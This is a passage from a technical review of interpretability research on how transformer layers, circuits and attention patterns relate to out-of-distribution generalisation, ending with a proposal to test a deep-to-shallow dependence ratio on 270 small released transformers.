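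That contrast doesn't necessarily mean that early layers specialise in generalisation. Later layers can amplify a disturbance in an early one, as Menta and colleagues' analysis indicates, so changing early layers could damage any ability more than changing later ones. The benchmarks also test ordinary performance, not performance under distribution shift.

The location of memorisation also depends on its kind. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, distinguished between training passages that a model can largely guess from their opening words and passages that it has to recall. Attention in lower layers mattered most for the guessed passages and attention in upper layers for the recalled ones.

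### When upper layers lack a fact

Late layers can also fail on new combinations of familiar facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. For example, if Anna's mother is Beth and Beth works at a bakery, the model has to work out where Anna's mother works. It saw every fact on its own in training, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a combined question. After training, the model could use one of these facts as the first step of a question, but not as the second.

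By layer 5, the model had usually identified the person in the middle, Beth. The upper layers then had to look up where she works, but they could do this only for facts that had already served as a second step during training. When a question involves a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on, so training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look anything up.

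Two repairs support this explanation. Retraining only layers 5 and above on the missing facts, presented as internal vectors, substantially improved accuracy. A looped design, in which the upper four layers share the weights of the lower four so that both can use the same stored facts, also improved it substantially. With looping, accuracy was 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and 84% when both did. On questions in ordinary English, the figures were 79% and 66%. However, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which also uses a transformer with shared weights, reports that the model's ability to apply a reasoning pattern in new domains remained limited.

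The problem in this case is that the upper layers never had a copy of the facts the lower layers had learned, not that they discarded useful content. Relying more on the upper layers wouldn't fix this, and neither would removing them, because the second step still has to happen somewhere.

### Early layers and mixed cases

Information in early layers can also be unreliable. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Probes from layer 4 onward were nearly perfect on simple statements. But when the statements contained "not", the probes on layers 4 to 10 rated the false statement as more likely to be true in almost every comparison. Probes on middle layers handled both forms well. This resembles the explanation in *Inside-Out*, in which shallow layers pick up patterns that hold only in the training domain.

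Other failures arise at different depths. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analysed Qwen3-0.6B's errors on realistic benchmarks and attributed some to middle layers that combine the context badly, and others to biases that build up in late layers and override the context. Late components can also be stable when the shift is mild. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined attention heads that help a model identify which of two people a sentence refers to. The effect of the most important head, in layer 9, barely changed when the sentences contained new places and objects (1.07 compared with 1.02).

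### Circuit stability

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) examines whether a model uses the same circuit for different versions of a task. Like *Inside-Out*, it weights each edge by the effect of ablating it, but it measures the effect on performance, which requires the correct answers.

Sun splits a task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and extracts a circuit $c_s$ for each subtask $s$. The similarity of two circuits is the rank correlation $\rho$ between their edge weights. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if the average similarity exceeds $\varepsilon$ for every way $\mathcal{S}$ of splitting the task in a chosen collection $\mathcal{P}$:

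$$\inf_{\mathcal{S} \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s, s' \sim \mathcal{S}}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon.$$

The rank version of the Circuit Shift Score uses the same correlation to compare familiar data with new data.

The first case study covers addition in Gemma-2-2B, with one to eight digits in each number. Sun grouped the 64 resulting circuits by linking those with a correlation of at least 0.6, which gave roughly five groups. Sums with the longer number first fell into a different group from those with the longer number second, although the order makes no difference to the answer. The model got 70% of sums right when it added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, but only 47% in the reverse order. It scored 67% on two six-digit numbers and 22% when the second number had seven digits.

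The second case study shows that a stable circuit isn't always desirable. Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluated logical expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions whose only operator is "not", parentheses don't affect the answer, yet the model used significantly different circuits for the two forms, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. In expressions that also contain "and" or "or", parentheses can change the answer, so a model should treat the two forms differently. The circuits again differed, but performance was much more stable.

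In the third study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking them to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and the similarity between circuits found in five random parts of the dataset. Because the parts were random, the similarity shows how much the circuits vary between samples, not how the models respond to a new kind of question.

These results fit the idea that inconsistent circuits accompany poor generalisation, but they come from a few models and tasks. A circuit can also change without its mechanism changing, as the word-copying experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed. Sun argues that duplicate mechanisms are a weakness, because a model with fewer of them is simpler and learning theory gives tighter guarantees for simpler models. But duplicates could also act as backups and make a model more robust. None of the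 three case studies breaks its results down by depth, so they can't show whether the unstable edges are shallow or deep.

### Attention patterns in 270 small transformers

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could classify the training data correctly by checking either that there were as many opening as closing parentheses, or that they were also properly nested. The OOD test used strings like "())(", which pass the first check but fail the second. All the models scored at least 99% on ID data, but some applied the counting rule to the new strings and others the nesting rule. Some one-layer models looked only at the first symbol.

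Attention patterns on in-distribution data helped predict which rule a model would use. Some attention heads distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened, which never happens in a properly nested string. Models with at least one such head were more likely to apply the nesting rule.

Ablation showed that this correlation wasn't always causal. Li and colleagues replaced all attention patterns with uniform attention to every earlier symbol. In models with heads that always focused on the impossible positions, OOD accuracy fell, as expected if the heads help to apply the rule. In models with a second type of head, whose focus depended on how the string ended, OOD accuracy rose. This second type was just as strongly correlated with the nesting rule but apparently interfered with it. The ablation changed every head at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one head.

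The same ablation lowered ID accuracy by only 0.5% on average, and its effects on ID and OOD accuracy were weakly correlated (0.24). A component can therefore seem unimportant on ID data but matter a lot on OOD data. This is a good reason to measure dependence using inputs from the target domain, as DDB does.

None of these heads appeared in the first layer of any model, and no one-layer model learned the nesting rule. But two-layer models favoured that rule more than three-layer models did, so adding layers didn't steadily improve generalisation.

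Other work measures how separately a model processes the parts of its input and uses this to predict success on new combinations of them. The abstract of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* reports a correlation of 0.94 between a measure of this separation and out-of-distribution accuracy, across four transformer designs and two benchmarks. Some of the designs are more modular by construction, so differences between designs could account for much of the correlation. *Assign and Add* describes a possible mechanism. Small transformers that handled new combinations of variables and numbers used the same addition module whether they received the numbers directly or through variables.

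### The missing ratio

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have computed a ratio of deep to shallow dependence for a collection of language models and compared it with OOD accuracy. The closest measure is the attribution centroid in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which gives the average depth of the edges that affect an answer:

$$\text{centroid} = \sum_\ell r_\ell\, a_\ell.$$

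Here $r_\ell$ is the relative depth of layer $\ell$ and $a_\ell$ is its share of the total edge weight. For example, four layers at depths 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have a centroid of 0.75. The edge weights come from the same method as those in *Inside-Out*, so the centroid could largely replace DDB. But the study uses the centroid to locate anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to shift the answer towards it, and doesn't relate the centroid to generalisation.

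Each of the other experiments covers only part of the comparison. Chang and colleagues compare layers within a model, as Odonnat and colleagues do with their language-model probes, so these results can't show which of two models will generalise better. Li and colleagues do compare models, but by their attention patterns.

The 270 small transformers would be a good place to start, because Li and colleagues have released their weights. None of the models was pretrained and their ID accuracies are almost the same, so differences in pretraining or ID accuracy could not explain a correlation between DDB and OOD accuracy. Researchers could compare the first layer with the last in the 90 three-layer models. These models cover six combinations of weight decay and number of attention heads, with 15 models each, so researchers could also compute the correlation among models trained with the same settings.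 For larger models, researchers could fine-tune one pretrained model many times on short chains of family relations, varying only the random seed, and check whether the copies with a higher DDB do better on longer chains.
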